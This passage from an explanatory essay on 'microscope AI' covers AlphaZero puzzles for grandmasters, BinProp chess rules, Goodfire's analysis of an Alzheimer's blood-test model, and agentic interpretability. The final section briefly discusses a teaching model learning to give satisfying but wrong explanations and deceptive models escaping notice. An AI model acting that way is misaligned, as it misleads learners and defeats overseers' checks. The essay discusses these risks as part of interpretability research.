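This is still the strongest case from games. The players probably learned something new, and AlphaZero's internals at least helped to choose the lessons. No one has independently checked the result, and doing so would be hard because DeepMind has shared the puzzles but not AlphaZero's code or games. Outsiders could give the puzzles to more players or check the moves with another chess program, but they couldn't repeat the extraction.

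The study also suggests that a network's knowledge might be read out without anyone putting it into words, which Microscope AI had seemed to require. A grandmaster learned from AlphaZero through examples, much as Carter and Nielsen had hoped people would absorb ideas from their font tool. That may be enough for a chess player, but a drug company would want something it could write down and test.

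### Rules from the outside

BinProp, a method developed by Press and Golubev of the AI company Nebius, produces explicit rules about chess without looking inside the chess program Stockfish. A language model proposes a rule as a short piece of code, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". BinProp then tests the rule on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as good for that player and 100,000 that it rates as bad. The rule about material is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so BinProp keeps it. It rejects rules that barely separate the two groups and most of those that largely repeat an existing rule. After 100 proposals, it uses the rules it has kept to explain particular moves.

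The researchers then tested the explanations on positions the model hadn't seen, including some that looked good but in which the player had thrown away the advantage. Those positions help catch explanations such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may be true but unrelated to why a move is good. An explanation's score is its accuracy on the type of position it handles worst. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average when it explained moves directly and 29.6% with BinProp. The method also works for Go, where Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

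They also tried an older method that does use a chess network's internals. It probes the network for 21 human concepts and passes the most relevant ones to a language model, which writes a commentary. With Fable 5 as the writer, it scored only 5.1%. This isn't a fair test of microscope AI, because the method can mention only concepts that people already knew, and the researchers had to turn its commentary into code before they could score it. But it does show that using a network's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

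Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with explanations the same models gave directly, and preferred BinProp's about 60% of the time, though the margin of error includes 50%. Most of the rules are also familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. BinProp therefore doesn't pass Filan's test either, and it isn't meant to reproduce the engine's reasoning. But like a plain forecast, it competes with microscopes, because people can get a clear, testable rule without studying the program's internals.

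### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Hubinger gave a cause of Alzheimer's disease as an example of what a microscope might find, and the best medical case so far also involves Alzheimer's. The biotechnology company Prima Mente built a model called Pleiades to detect the disease from a blood sample. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades analyses these fragments and the chemical marks on them, which help control which genes are active.

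According to the trade publication GEN, Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in groups of patients, and 97% when combined with measurements of certain proteins. Those figures describe the model's outputs but don't show what in the blood those outputs were based on.

Prima Mente asked the interpretability company Goodfire to find out. Goodfire says the model was difficult to study because the data were limited, the design was complicated, the samples differed in many ways, and the model could not communicate in ordinary language. This last difficulty makes it a good subject for a microscope, because researchers could not get an explanation by asking for one.

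Goodfire concluded that Pleiades was using the lengths of the DNA fragments, and proposed these lengths as a new class of biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) for Alzheimer's. To test this, its researchers trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. That model's AUC, the measure Caruana used for the pneumonia models, was 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5.

This work follows the 2019 procedure more closely than the chess study does. Researchers inspected a trained network, stated what they had found in a form others could use, and tested it without the network. A laboratory could now measure fragment lengths in other patients without running Pleiades. The finding also depended on examining the network's internals, which may not be true of the grandmasters' lessons.

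Its novelty is harder to judge. Cancer researchers had already used fragment lengths to look for tumours, so only the connection with Alzheimer's would be new. Goodfire sells interpretability and Prima Mente was its customer, so both companies benefit if the finding looks important. Goodfire calls the work an early example and a pilot study.

The main danger is that a pattern in the data may be real but misleading, like the one Caruana found with asthma and pneumonia. Suppose most of the Alzheimer's patients came from one clinic that left blood samples standing longer before processing them. If the delay changed the fragment lengths, both models would learn to recognise the clinic. The simple model would seem to confirm the discovery because it would contain the same mistake. Goodfire lists confounders of this general kind among the project's difficulties, along with doubt about which signals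 would hold for new patients. Another group would have to find the same pattern in people from other clinics before doctors could rely on it.

Fragment lengths might be a reliable biomarker that helps doctors detect the disease earlier, but they wouldn't be its cause and might not suggest how to treat it. Prima Mente also hoped to learn about mechanisms that drugs could target, but a difference in fragment length is at most a clue to such a mechanism.

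The company also had the more modest aim of deciding which of thousands of possible biomarkers deserved expensive laboratory work. A microscope could be very useful for this even if many of its suggestions were wrong. If researchers test 2,000 candidates at the usual 5% threshold and none is connected with the disease, about 100 will still look promising by chance. If inspecting a model reduces the list to 20, researchers still need to test those candidates, but they can afford to test each one properly on new patients.

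*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats microscope AI as a method of scientific discovery and says that most scientists can't yet use it. Even Prima Mente, which built Pleiades, needed outside specialists to learn what the model was doing.

Microscope AI is much easier to adopt under this definition because nobody has to give anything up. Prima Mente can sell a blood test based on its model's outputs and also study the model's internals. But the proposal then loses most of its purpose as a safety measure, which was to give people a reason not to build agents.

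### Asking the model to teach

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, has since argued for getting knowledge out of language models by talking to them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should teach a person over a long conversation, working out what the person knows and misunderstands and choosing its explanations to suit. They call this agentic because the model takes the initiative and doesn't just answer questions. They call the older approach, in which researchers examine the model's internals themselves, inspective.

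They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, and invent a word for a concept that has no human name. It could then set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answer questions about them. The grandmasters in the earlier study saw AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't ask why their own moves were worse.

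Such a teacher could probably convey much more than a set of puzzles could. Describing a large network might take 27 million words, but the student wouldn't have to read them all, because the model would select whatever the student needed next.

But this approach gives up the main safety feature of microscope AI. Byrnes wanted a system that doesn't choose its outputs for their effects on people, but a good teacher chooses explanations for their effect on the student. The model needs a detailed picture of what its student believes, and it succeeds by changing those beliefs, so it may learn to give explanations that are satisfying but wrong.

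Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so inspection may be better when the stakes are high. They argue that most advanced models don't yet show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up with what the models know.

Their approach is also difficult to evaluate, since every student will have a different conversation and might come away with different ideas, whereas a direction in AlphaZero's network is the same for everyone who examines it. They suggest asking the model for a written summary at the end, which others could criticise. In chess, one could also measure whether the student plays better. For a claim about Alzheimer's disease, the student's confidence would prove very little, and somebody would still have to run an experiment to test the claim.

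Kim and colleagues also describe a way to combine the two approaches, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the model while asking it to explain what had changed. If its explanation didn't match what they saw inside, they would have reason to distrust it. The method would offer some of the convenience of a teacher without requiring people to rely entirely on the model's explanations, but it would work only as well as their tools for reading the model.
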